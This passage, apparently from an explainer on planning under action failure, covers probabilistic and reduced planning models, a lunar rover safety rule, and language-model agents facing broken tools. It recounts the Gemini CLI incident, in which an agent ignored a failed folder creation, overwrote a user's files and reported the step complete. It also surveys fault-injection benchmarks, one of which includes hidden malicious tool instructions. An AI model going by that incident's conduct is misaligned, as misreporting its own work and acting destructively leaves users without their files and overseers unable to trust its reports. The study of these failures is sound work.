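| Two cars stuck in mud | 60% | 81% | 14% | 24% |
| Cooking and cleaning for guests | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last problem, cooking may dirty the floor, so the order and timing of the work matter. Only the version that chooses its starting times succeeded.

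TP-MCTS can handle larger problems than the older planner, but its success rate also falls as problems grow. In a problem about repairing fuses by matchlight, Berman and colleagues report that the earliest-start version's success rate fell from 95% on the smallest instance to 46% on the largest. The experiments also assumed that no time passed while the planner searched. This matters little if a search takes a second and an action takes an hour, but it overstates the planner's performance if the two durations are closer.

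### Several guesses about the starting state

POrTAL, the robot planner from the household search example, prepares for a different source of mismatch, a wrong belief about the starting state. It repeatedly picks a possible arrangement of the missing objects, favoring likelier ones, and uses a classical planner to find a complete plan for it. It adds that plan to a tree and marks the points where an observation could show that the assumed arrangement was wrong. Later plans start from those points, so the robot can compare first moves across many arrangements.

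*POrTAL* compares this planner with FF-Replan and with POMCP, a tree-search method that finds the best policy given enough time. In a simulated office and a two-floor building, each missing item or person had between two and ten possible locations. POrTAL needed fewer steps than FF-Replan when all the locations were equally likely, and no more steps when one was much more likely than the others. Its advantage was clearest in the two-floor building, where an elevator ride took ten actions each way, so FF-Replan used many steps by going straight to the most likely location.

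With four seconds per action, POrTAL also beat POMCP with 16 seconds whenever one location was much more likely than the others, even though POMCP had received extra hints about useful subgoals. POMCP began to do better only when many locations were equally likely.

In all of these tests, actions always work and sensors are never wrong, so the tests don't cover dropped containers or broken wheels. The researchers also expect POrTAL to perform poorly on some problems in which the robot has to plan ahead to avoid dead ends, and they haven't tested it on a physical robot.

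### Irreversible actions on the Moon

An actor can also limit its caution to actions it can't undo. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes actions, and a separate program decides which ones the rover may carry out.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only recorded spare turns out to be unusable. Working modules are installed in other units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. That permission takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

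The program follows a method named AKR and marks each fact as true, false or undecided, based only on physical measurements and a small set of trusted facts. The rover may perform a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false. For example, it may look for a spare on a shelf that could be empty, because a failed search loses only a little time. Before an irreversible action, the rover must verify every precondition, including permission from Earth. The program chooses the quickest set of measurements that would settle the undecided preconditions. If no measurement can settle them in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not safely perform.

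Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action starts with a false precondition under this rule, whatever the language model proposes and however wrong the inventory is. They compared AKR with two simpler rules. One, based on a planner called the K-replanner, is to verify everything before every action. The other is to act on any assumption not known to be false, as FF-Replan does.

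| Measure | Verify everything | Act on assumptions | AKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder missions completed in the full rover simulation | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Median time, relative to the fastest run of the same mission | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Simplified trials with a hazardous action (21,000 per rule, correct measurements) | 0% | 7% | 0% |

A hazardous action here means an irreversible one that started with a false precondition. The completion rates are almost the same, so counting only completed missions would have missed the main difference. Across the 58 full simulations with AKR, the program held back 23 irreversible actions whose preconditions were undecided. The language model proposed 19 of them, and the researchers inserted the other four. In 36 simulations with the assumption-based rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions, and eight were hazardous.

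The study also tested two systems that follow procedures written in advance, as current spacecraft do. Neither completed any of the seven missions with unforeseen faults, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs. After engineers had seen the faults and revised the procedures for the six single-fault missions, one system completed four of those missions and the other completed all six.

The proof's main condition holds only approximately, since 0.7% of the rover's sensor values were wrong. In the simplified trials, hazardous actions appeared only when the error rate reached 5%, in two of 1,000 trials. But the errors in those trials were independent, whereas a shadow or a blocked camera could corrupt several measurements at once. The reported times also exclude the language model's thinking time, a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR.

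The rule also classifies actions by their intended results. Picking up an item counts as reversible because the rover can put it back. But the rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place something, and it cannot lift anything off the ground. Five of the 58 AKR runs ended with an item out of reach. Checking preconditions could not have prevented those drops, but a model that listed a drop among the possible results of picking something up would have shown that a "reversible" action could lead to a dead end.

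## How much failure a model should include

Each failure that a modeller adds to the prediction function γ gives the planner more cases to consider, and a model with every conceivable failure may be too large for any planner to solve. But each failure left out is a problem for the actor during execution. If the model includes no failures, for example, the climber can end up going down without the ladder. To decide which failures to include, the modeller has to compare the harm they would do with the extra computation needed to plan for them.

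### The defence of simple models

Ghallab and colleagues describe a planning model as an imperfect approximation that must balance accuracy against computing time and ease of understanding. They argue that the errors of a deterministic model may be acceptable "if they are infrequent and do not have severe consequences", and that models without the classical assumptions may be much harder to build and reason with. Nau gives the same two conditions in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, add that deterministic models can be desirable because they are relatively easy to construct and use.

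This argument has three stated premises: errors are rare, they do little harm, and richer models require more resources. It also has two unstated premises, that the actor notices its failures and can recover from them. A later chapter of the 2016 textbook makes both explicit, saying that modelling only the nominal case often makes sense when the actor monitors execution, detects failures and recovers, for example by replanning.

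How infrequent errors need to be for a model to leave them out depends on how many actions it takes to fix them. Suppose robot r1 has a quick grip that takes one action and a careful grip that takes three and never slips. A deterministic model predicts that both will work, so the planner always chooses the quick one. If the quick grip slips with probability p, r1 needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is more than three only when p is above two thirds. Up to that point the planner makes the right choice, even though the model's prediction may be wrong more than half the time.

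Some actions have no nominal case, such as a customer's choice between cash and card. A model that predicts only one result for such an action will often be wrong, and a payment service that can handle only one payment method doesn't work. Ghallab and colleagues call nondeterministic modelling "a must" for these actions.

The harm must also be *mild*, because rarity alone does not make up for a fatal error. The actor has to account for a severe failure before acting, since there may be no second chance. But a richer model reduces the harm only if the actor has a safer alternative.

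Richer models generally take more effort, though some additions take very little. For example, including the fall of container c1 adds one entry to r1's policy. When a failure is this easy to include, the defence gives no reason to leave it out. Planning time also matters less when the actor can plan while moving.

An actor cannot start to recover from a failure it does not notice. If it misses failures, it needs a better sensor or an extra check. Adding more possible results to the model is not enough, because a policy can choose the right response only if the actor observes which result occurred. A richer model can help the planner decide when to check, since in a deterministic model every check looks like a wasted action.

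An actor may be unable to *recover* for two main reasons, which call for different remedies. If the failure leads to a dead end, the planner needs a model that includes the dead end. If the cause is a persistent fault, such as r1's broken loading platform, the actor needs to diagnose the fault instead.

A richer model is still incomplete, so the actor still needs to recover from failures. Ghallab and colleagues consider alternating planning with acting even more useful with a nondeterministic model than with a deterministic one, because the actor can observe which result occurred and ignore the others. An actor therefore needs a way to replan with either kind of model, and the modeller has to decide which failures to leave to replanning.

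### The expected cost of failures

Suppose an actor has λ failures per task on average. It cannot recover from a share u of them, and each of those causes a loss L. Recovering from each of the others costs r. The expected cost of failures per task is then

λ[(1 − u)r + uL].

For example, suppose r1 fails once in every five deliveries and needs five actions to recover, so λ = 0.2 and r = 5. If r1 can recover from every failure, u = 0 and failures add one action to the average delivery. If it cannot recover from 2% of them, and each of those loses a container worth 10,000 actions, failures add about 41 actions. Recoverable failures are 98% of the total but add only about one of the 41 actions.

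| Share of failures that are unrecoverable | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 3 | 21 |
| 2% | 5 | 41 | 401 |

With L = 10,000, unrecoverable failures cost as much as all the others together when they are only about one failure in 2,000.

A richer model would save fewer than 41 actions per delivery, because some losses happen whatever the actor does. Suppose it prevents three quarters of the losses, which saves 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.75 × 10,000 = 30 actions per delivery. But r1 takes a safer route that adds two actions, and the extra planning time is equivalent to three more. If building the model takes as much work as 50,000 actions, the savings make up for it after 50,000/(30 − 5) = 2,000 deliveries. If r1 could recover from every failure, they never would, because preventing every failure would save only one action per delivery, fewer than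 the five the model adds.

The model may avoid fewer than three quarters of failures. A perfect planner would have avoided only about 40% of FF-Replan's failures on the three problems from the 2004 competition for which the organisers calculated the best possible success rate. If the model also avoided 40%, it would save 16 actions per delivery and break even after about 4,500 deliveries.

### Why the average can mislead

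If r1 never has more than one failure per delivery, 80% of deliveries need no extra actions, 19.6% need five, and 0.4% end in a loss, which counts as 10,000. The average is about 41 extra actions, but no single delivery is near that figure. The average is a reasonable guide for a fleet that makes many thousands of deliveries and can absorb the losses, but a poor one for a planetary rover whose first loss ends the mission. The rover's operators might prefer to limit the probability of any loss. With an average of one loss in 250 deliveries, the chance of at least one loss in 100 deliveries is 33%.

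The other 67% of the time, r1's operators would see in their records an average of about one action per delivery, which is what the formula gives for u = 0.

Estimating u takes many failures. If 100 failures in a row were recoverable, which would take about 500 deliveries to observe, the operators could conclude with 95% confidence only that u is below about 3%. With L = 10,000, the expected cost could then be anywhere from 1 to about 61 actions per delivery. To show that losses add less than one action per delivery, the operators would need about 6,000 failures without a loss, or 30,000 deliveries. The estimate would also hold only for the routes and actions that r1 used during those deliveries. A new planner that sent r1 along the quay could raise u even if the robot itself didn't change.

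L is hard to set because someone has to decide how many actions a lost container is worth, but a rough answer is often enough. In the example, if the operators spread the work of building the model over 10,000 deliveries, the model takes the equivalent of ten actions per delivery in total. It prevents 0.003 losses per delivery, so it is worth having if L is above about 3,300. It is therefore worth building even if the operators can't decide whether L is 10,000 or 50,000.

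Some planners cannot run without a value for L. For the competition tests in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) capped the expected cost of every state at 500 so that dead ends would not make it infinite. They acknowledge that the cap influences the planner's decisions and hides the true effect of dead ends. A planner with this cap would send r1 along the quay, even though the inland road is better if a lost container counts for more than about 1,000 actions.

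### Choosing which failures to include

A modeller can apply the calculation to each failure separately. In the earlier comparison of the quay with the inland road, for example, a model that included only the harbour would leave out about 95% of the failures on the quay but account for about 99% of their cost.

A modeller can sometimes protect the actor from a failure by changing which result a deterministic model predicts, without adding any results. Pineda and Zilberstein tested this on ten problems from triangle Tireworld, where only one path has a spare tire at every location. Their optimistic model predicted that no move would cause a flat, and their pessimistic model predicted that every move would. The two models were equally simple, but planning with the pessimistic model succeeded in 478 of 500 trials and planning with the optimistic one in 44. All 22 failures with the pessimistic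 model came on the largest problem, where the planner ran out of time.

Pessimism does not work everywhere, and Pineda and Zilberstein found no rule of thumb for choosing the result to keep. They instead wrote a program that tries every possible choice on the smallest problem of a given kind. It simulates each resulting model and keeps the one with the highest success rate, using the average cost to break ties. The search took about two minutes at most and produced these models:

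| Kind of problem | What the chosen model predicts |
|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | Every move causes a flat tire |
| Exploding Blocksworld | A charge goes off when the gripper puts a block on the table, but not when it puts one on another block |
| Blocksworld | Two of the five actions always fail and the other three always work |
| Zenotravel (air travel) | Every attempt to finish a stage of the journey works, even where the real chance is one in 25 |

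The method assumes that a choice that works on a small problem also works on larger ones of the same kind. That was true for triangle Tireworld and Zenotravel, where the chosen models succeeded in nearly every trial on all ten problems. In Exploding Blocksworld, the chosen model succeeded at all on only three of ten problems, so changing the predicted result was not enough there.

### Planning for a limited number of exceptions

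Pineda and Zilberstein's *reduced models* are a compromise between a deterministic model and a full probabilistic one. The modeller divides each action's possible results into *primary outcomes*, which can occur any number of times, and *exceptions*, which can occur at most k times in a plan. A counter in the state records how many more exceptions are allowed. While it is above zero, the planner uses the true probabilities of all the results. When it reaches zero, the planner ignores exceptions and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes so that they add up to 1. The counter resembles the one in fault-tolerant planning, but here the planner minimizes expected cost instead of looking for a guarantee.

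For example, suppose the quick grip holds c1 half the time, slips 48% of the time and drops c1 into the harbour 2% of the time:

| Primary outcomes | k | What the planner assumes about the quick grip |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | It always holds |
| Hold and slip | 0 | It holds 51% of the time and slips 49% |
| Hold | 1 | It has its true probabilities until one exception occurs, and always holds after that |

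The first row is ordinary single-outcome determinization. The second gives a good estimate of how many retries r1 will need but leaves out the harbour. In the third, the planner accounts for the harbour, since one exception is enough to lose c1. If c1 were lost only when the gripper slipped and a safety net also tore, k would have to be at least 2.

An actor may meet more than k exceptions, so Pineda and Zilberstein combine the model with replanning. When the counter reaches zero, the actor performs one more action from its old plan. Meanwhile, the planner prepares a new plan for every state that this action could lead to, with the counter reset to k. If planning takes no longer than the action, the actor never has to wait. The old plan assumes that no more exceptions will happen, so the one action performed during replanning can carry a risk that the planner ignored.

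Pineda and Zilberstein measured the trade-off on a simulated racetrack with 34,897 states. A car has to reach the finish in as few moves as possible by changing its speed in two directions. One time in ten it slips and its speed doesn't change, and there is a further 5% chance that the acceleration is wrong in one direction. The researchers calculated the exact expected number of moves, including the effects of replanning, for three finishing positions. The table gives results for models with one primary outcome per action:

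| Exceptions planned for | Extra moves compared with the best policy | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–35% | About 0.01% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 2 | 1.0–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Planning for one exception removed most of the extra moves and took less than 2% of the full model's planning time. Allowing a third exception saved less than 1% of the moves, and for one finishing position it made planning slower than with the full model. Planning can slow down because the exception counter multiplies the number of possible states, so a reduced model is smaller than the full one only if the limit on exceptions makes most of those states unreachable.

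A simple model can also lead to better decisions than a complete one when planning time is short. In a second experiment, the planner had a fixed time to plan during each action, from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds. With 0.2 seconds or less, it did best using a model with one primary outcome and one exception. With the full model, it needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to do about as well.

The benefit of adding a second primary outcome depends heavily on which one the modeller picks. In one test, the researchers used outcomes they had learned from a smaller track. When the model allowed no exceptions, adding a second outcome shortened the race by about 4% for two of the finishing positions and lengthened it slightly for the third. In a separate test, they tried every combination of outcomes on each of three tracks and kept the best. On the largest track, with 24,587 states, the best single-outcome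 model needed 49% more moves than the best policy, and the best two-outcome model needed only 12% more.

All-outcomes determinization did worst, with roughly double the best policy's cost on all three tracks. Its plans could skip accelerating and rely on an unlikely error to push the car in the right direction.

The racetrack results provide little evidence about severe failures, because plans were scored only by the number of moves. They also depend on knowing the error rates exactly. Pineda and Zilberstein note that one can construct problems where allowing more exceptions (a higher k) leads to a worse plan.

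### Extending a plan until replanning is unlikely

RFF, which won the 2008 competition, limits the probability that the actor will have to replan, rather than the number of exceptions. After FF makes a first plan, RFF looks for states that the real actions could reach but for which the plan has no action. If the probability of reaching such a state is above a threshold ρ, RFF calls FF from some of those states, adds the new actions and checks again. In one version, a new plan only has to reach a state that RFF has already solved.

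Suppose r1's grip holds 90% of the time, slips 8% and drops c1 into the harbour 2%, and c1 falls off on one loaded drive in ten. The usual three-step plan covers a slip, because a slip leaves r1 in the starting state. It doesn't cover c1 falling off during a drive or dropping into the harbour, and there is about a 12% chance of reaching one of those states. With ρ = 0.2, RFF would accept this plan. With ρ = 0.05, it would add the drive back after a fall, then stop, because the only outcome left uncovered would be c1 dropping into the harbour, with a probability of about 2.4%.

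The threshold doesn't account for how serious a failure is, so a 2.4% chance of losing the container counts the same as a 2.4% chance of having to drive back. In the cost formula, a low threshold reduces how often the actor has to stop and replan, but not necessarily u or L. RFF is most useful when replanning is slow and most failures are recoverable.

Pineda and Zilberstein compared RFF with FF-LAO\*, their own planner for large problems. FF-LAO\* reasons with probabilities while the exception counter is above zero and calls FF once it reaches zero. They also tested SSiPP, which looks only a few steps ahead but uses the true probabilities. Each planner had 20 minutes to attempt each of ten problems 50 times. These are the results for Exploding Blocksworld:

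| Planner | Successes out of 500 |
|---|---|
| FF-LAO\*, three exceptions | 252 |
| SSiPP | 250 |
| FF-LAO\*, one exception | 214 |
| FF-Replan, all-outcomes | 200 |
| FF-Replan, single-outcome | 187 |
| RFF, ρ = 0.2 | 187 |

RFF succeeded no more often than the single-outcome version of FF-Replan, which does not prepare for failures. In Zenotravel, RFF failed almost every trial because, like that version, it planned only with the most likely result of each action. In ordinary Blocksworld, where every mistake is recoverable, all the planners succeeded every time.

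The comparison somewhat favours FF-LAO\*. Pineda and Zilberstein tried limits from zero to three exceptions and reported the best one for each kind of problem, but they ran their own implementation of RFF with a single threshold. A lower threshold might have led RFF to prepare for more of the explosions. The gap of two successes between FF-LAO\* and SSiPP is far too small to matter. Still, both planners that used probabilities for the next few steps or failures did much better than the ones that didn't, without having to solve the full problem.

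### Models learned from a robot's own experience

When a robot learns its model from data, including more of an action's possible results may take almost no extra work. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues trained neural networks on 160,000 random pick-and-place actions by a simulated robot arm. One network learned to describe each arrangement of blocks with a small set of true-or-false symbols. They then grouped all cases with the same symbols and action. Their deterministic model keeps only the most frequent result in each group, while their probabilistic model keeps every result and its frequency.

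To plan with the probabilistic model, the system randomly picks one result for each action according to these frequencies, which gives a deterministic model. It does this 100 times, runs a classical planner on each resulting model and prefers the plan that comes up most often. Each problem has a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement that the researchers produced with one to five random actions. The robot succeeds if every block ends up within 5 centimetres of its target.

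The researchers also built a fuller system called bilevel. Before the robot moves, a second network predicts where the blocks will end up under each candidate plan. If no plan passes this test, the system searches for one using exact positions instead of symbols. The replanning version observes the blocks after an action and plans again. The maximum number of rounds is one less than the number of actions used to make the goal.

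| Actions used to make the goal | Deterministic model | Probabilistic model | Bilevel system | Bilevel system with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 71.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 44.6% | 54.9% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 43.9% | 74% | 85% |
| 4 | 27.6% | 35.7% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 28.9% | 60% | 72% |

The probabilistic model raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, but this is only weak evidence that planning for failures helps, because the plans are still lists of actions with no responses to failures. Much of the variation in results also comes from the symbols. Two arrangements described by the same symbols can differ by a few centimetres, so the same action may work in one and fail in the other. Keeping the less frequent results lets the planner find plans that the deterministic model rules out.

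The bilevel system did far better than either symbolic model, which suggests that precise positions mattered more than a longer list of results. Its test was also reliable, since 94.2% of the plans that passed succeeded and 90.9% of those that failed would not have worked. Dogangun and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the bilevel system and one that always searched with exact positions. The bilevel system searched with exact positions only when a symbolic plan failed the test. It solved about 60% of problems with symbols alone, in an average of 0.006 seconds each, compared with 0.93 seconds for the full search on the same problems.

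Replanning added another 9 to 13 points. Almost all of that gain came from the search with exact positions, because starting from an observed arrangement stopped prediction errors from building up. Replanning rarely helped the symbolic planner, which usually failed because the training data contained no example of the action the robot needed. That example was still missing when the planner ran again.

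Dogangun and colleagues tested replanning only with the bilevel system, so their results don't show whether a deterministic model with replanning would match a probabilistic model without it. A direct comparison would need to test both models with and without replanning on the same problems. It would also need to include some failures that the robot cannot undo, since a misplaced block requires little more than another attempt.

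## Language-model agents and failed tool calls

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model's commands. The model reads the user's request and writes a *tool call*, such as a command to create a folder or search for flights. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next tool call. This loop resembles Run-Lookahead because the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. But the agent has no explicit transition function γ(s, a). Its tools usually have descriptions in ordinary language rather than formal preconditions and effects, and no fixed set of variables records the current state.

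The agent still makes predictions, because each command it writes relies on assumptions about the current state. If it writes a command to create a folder and then one to move a file there, the second works as intended only if the folder exists. When the first command returns an error message, the model can take it into account, and its training may help it interpret messages that no modeller anticipated. When the output is missing, ambiguous or wrong, the agent may continue as if the command had succeeded. Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so a failure without a message looks the same as a success. The prediction is also hard to correct, because there is no written precondition to edit.

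### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for working with code and files. He wanted to move his coding experiments to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", according to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot. The steps below come from WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), except for the fourth, which comes from Vanlightly's blog post about the incident, *Remediation*.

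1. The agent noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
3. It ran `move` commands to send the files to the missing folder.
4. It listed the contents of the old folder, found no files there and reported that this stage of the work was complete.
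5. The user couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the changes. The agent couldn't find the files either, and told him that they were lost.

On Windows, if the destination of a `move` command doesn't exist, the command gives the file that name instead of putting it in a folder. With three files, a, b and c, the user's explanation of the loss works like this:

| Command | Predicted contents of the new folder | What exists under the folder's name |
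|---|---|---|
| Move a | a | One file, with the contents of a |
| Move b | a, b | One file, with the contents of b |
| Move c | a, b, c | One file, with the contents of c |

The agent checked its work in step 4, but it looked in the old folder, which would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or had overwritten one another. Listing the new folder straight after `mkdir` would have revealed the problem before any file moved. WinBuzzer calls this a "read-after-write" check. In PLANEX's terms, the folder's existence is part of the kernel of every remaining plan that still has a file to move. According to the user's account, the first `move` only renamed a file and the loss began with the second, so even a check between the two would have been in time.

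Some of these steps are better documented than others. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to what it calls a "purported" record of the whole session. Vanlightly read the transcript, and his summary covers the commands, their order, the listing of the old folder and the agent's report of success. The user inferred the overwriting from how Windows handles `move`.

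The agent gave a different explanation in its final message, which was quoted in a discussion on frontpage, a mirror of Hacker News. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". This is weak evidence, because the model wrote it from the same text that had misled it earlier. The two explanations differ on what happened to the files, but both start from a missing folder, so the same check would have stopped the agent.

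### Experiments with broken tools

A single incident can't show how often agents make such mistakes, so researchers have built benchmarks (sets of scored test tasks) in which some tools are designed to fail.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, which uses 270 simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel and sending messages. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools that they must search as they go. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run, then replays it with one tool response changed, so any difference in the agent's behaviour follows from that change.

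*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with MCP-Injector. This program alters messages sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) tests the oldest models.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | Nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 400, each run without a fault and with four kinds of fault | Explicit or implicit, transient or permanent |
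| PlanBench-XL | Ten, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 327 | Error messages, wrong values, and tools that do something similar to what the agent needs |
| AgentCheck | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 120 | 12 types, including timeouts, outdated data and hidden malicious instructions |
| MCP-Injector | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 25, each run three times per setting | A mix based on faults that users and developers reported |
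| ReliabilityBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 20 | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete responses, changed formats and outdated data |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since the tests in these five studies. The most recent study, from October 2026, uses two of the older and smaller models in the table. The results therefore show which faults were hardest for earlier models, but not how often the best current agents fail.

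### What ToolMaze's 37% and 3.66 measure

ToolMaze classifies faults by whether they return an error and whether they persist. An *explicit* fault returns an error, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". An *implicit* fault, which corresponds to a silent failure, returns a correctly formatted response whose contents make no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. A *transient* fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a *permanent* one affects every call.

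The main measure is the *recovery rate*, the share of runs in which the agent responded correctly to the fault, counting only runs in which it encountered the fault. A correct response may be to retry, use another tool, or stop if the task has become impossible. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task for another reason.

Zhu and colleagues report that the recovery rate falls by around 37% when faults are implicit. This is a difference in percentage points, averaged over all nine models. It comes from runs in which the instructions warned the agent that tools might fail:

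| Fault | Explicit | Implicit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.75 points |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.54 points |
| Average | 59.8% | 22.6% | 37.15 points |

In relative terms, the average recovery rate falls by about 62%. The difference is smaller for permanent faults because agents often fail to recover from them even when they get an error message. Retrying doesn't help, so the agent has to find another route or recognise that none exists.

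Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the six models with published weights. For each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), success on tasks without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. The figure of 3.66 is the ratio of these two increases.

This ratio is a rough description of six models, not a general law. The models come from several companies, so they differ in training as well as size. The two Qwen3.5 models are more comparable because they belong to the same family. The larger has about 11 times as many parameters, but it completed 42.0% of the tasks without faults under the standard instructions, compared with 41.5% for the smaller. Much of the fitted rise therefore probably reflects differences between model families.

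Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of gpt-oss. When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either model. Size alone gave no large, reliable improvement in either study's tests, though neither study rules out that larger models can recover better.

### Bad data causes more trouble than errors

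Silent faults did the most harm in PlanBench-XL, as they did in ToolMaze. Liu and colleagues replaced the same tools in each PlanBench-XL task with different kinds of faulty substitute. One kind returned an error, another returned a wrong value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, and a third performed a related but different function. All the models compared were least accurate with the wrong values. Agents were also most likely to pass a faulty tool's output to another tool in this condition, so a single bad value can affect several later steps.

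AgentCheck shows a similar pattern. On average, agents handled 9.2 out of 10 scenarios correctly when a tool failed outright or changed its format, but only 4.8 out of 10 when the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India and the tool returns a figure of 1.21 billion, labeled with the census year, 2011. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

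Total scores ranged from 77 out of 120 for Llama 3.3 70B to 105 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent can pass by reporting that a tool has failed, so these scores don't measure task completion. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

A careful reader could also notice most of the silent faults in these tests, such as "tuna" given as a refund status or a census that is out of date. A plausible wrong number, like those produced by the defective processors that Google and Meta studied, would be harder to detect, so the tests may understate the harm silent faults can do.

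### Finding another route

When a tool stays broken, the agent has to replan. PlanBench-XL tests this by blocking tools while always leaving at least one working route through each task. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks with no tools blocked. Its accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.36% when that route was always the longest one.

A lack of information can't explain all of these failures. In 71.1% of the wrong turns in failed runs with blocked tools, the agent had already found a tool that would have brought it closer to the goal. It often chose a tool that had appeared more recently in its search results instead. Even when no tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 made progress at first in most of its failed runs, then took a wrong turn and got no further.

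In one experiment, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. With up to five such reminders, most models improved by less than five percentage points. The experiment used the correct answer to decide when to send the reminders, so a real user couldn't give them as reliably.

ToolMaze suggests that a substitute helps if it is easy to find. Agents recovered most often when a single step had a direct replacement. They did worse when no replacement existed and the correct response might be to stop. They also did worse when tasks had several branches and more complicated alternatives.

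### How common the different faults are

ToolMaze gives equal weight to its four kinds of fault, but real tools may not fail in those proportions. To find a more realistic mix, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 MCP projects. A language model classified 14,829 of them as reports of failures. Among faults whose type and duration were clear, 91.3% were permanent and 71.2% produced an explicit error. Explicit permanent faults made up 65.6% of the total, and explicit transient ones only 0.7%.

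This mix probably understates both transient and silent faults, because people are less likely to report a problem that disappears on the second try and can't report one they never notice. Iannillo and colleagues accordingly describe their experiment as a stress test. If the mix were typical, the most common fault would be one from which agents recovered only 38% of the time, and ToolMaze's high recovery rate for explicit transient faults would matter little in practice.

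Faults drawn from this mix lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and the software around it, so counting only finished runs would have hidden most of the drop in scores.

Some runs scored well because the agent ignored its tools. In a unit-conversion task, one agent calculated every answer from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request but 1.2 for tool use. Answering from memory might be harmless for converting units, but an agent can't know a current bank balance that way.

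Some of the fall in scores may also come from tasks that no agent could have completed, because MCP-Injector chooses faults at random and has no rule that keeps a working route open. The experiment can't separate these tasks from ones that a better agent would have completed.

The software around the model may also affect recovery. Iannillo and colleagues ran each model in three agent frameworks, which differ in how they present errors and determine when to stop. Scores fell least in LangChain, but the evidence for a difference between frameworks was borderline, and the framework with the largest fall also had several times as many faults per run.

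ReliabilityBench reports more favourable results, though with older models and simpler tasks. When roughly one tool call in six failed, agents using a basic loop of reasoning and action recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents that also wrote reflections on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance. Gupta reports that rate limits, which temporarily block an agent that makes too many calls, did more harm than timeouts, but the difference was only four runs. Agents completed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. The paper's most prominent result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the user's request, not from breaking a tool.

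### Reading back results and retrying

An agent *reads back* a result by making a separate call to observe what the last one changed. After creating a folder, it lists the folder, and after booking a flight, it fetches the booking. The check has to distinguish success from failure, unlike the Gemini agent's look at the old folder. It should also use a different source where possible, since a faulty tool may report its own mistake as a success.

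None of the five studies measures read-back checks on their own. The nearest evidence comes from ToolMaze's two sets of instructions. The longer set warned the agent that tools might fail, told it to consider whether each result made sense, and told it to stop if no available approach could work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed:

| Model | Instructions | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
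|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
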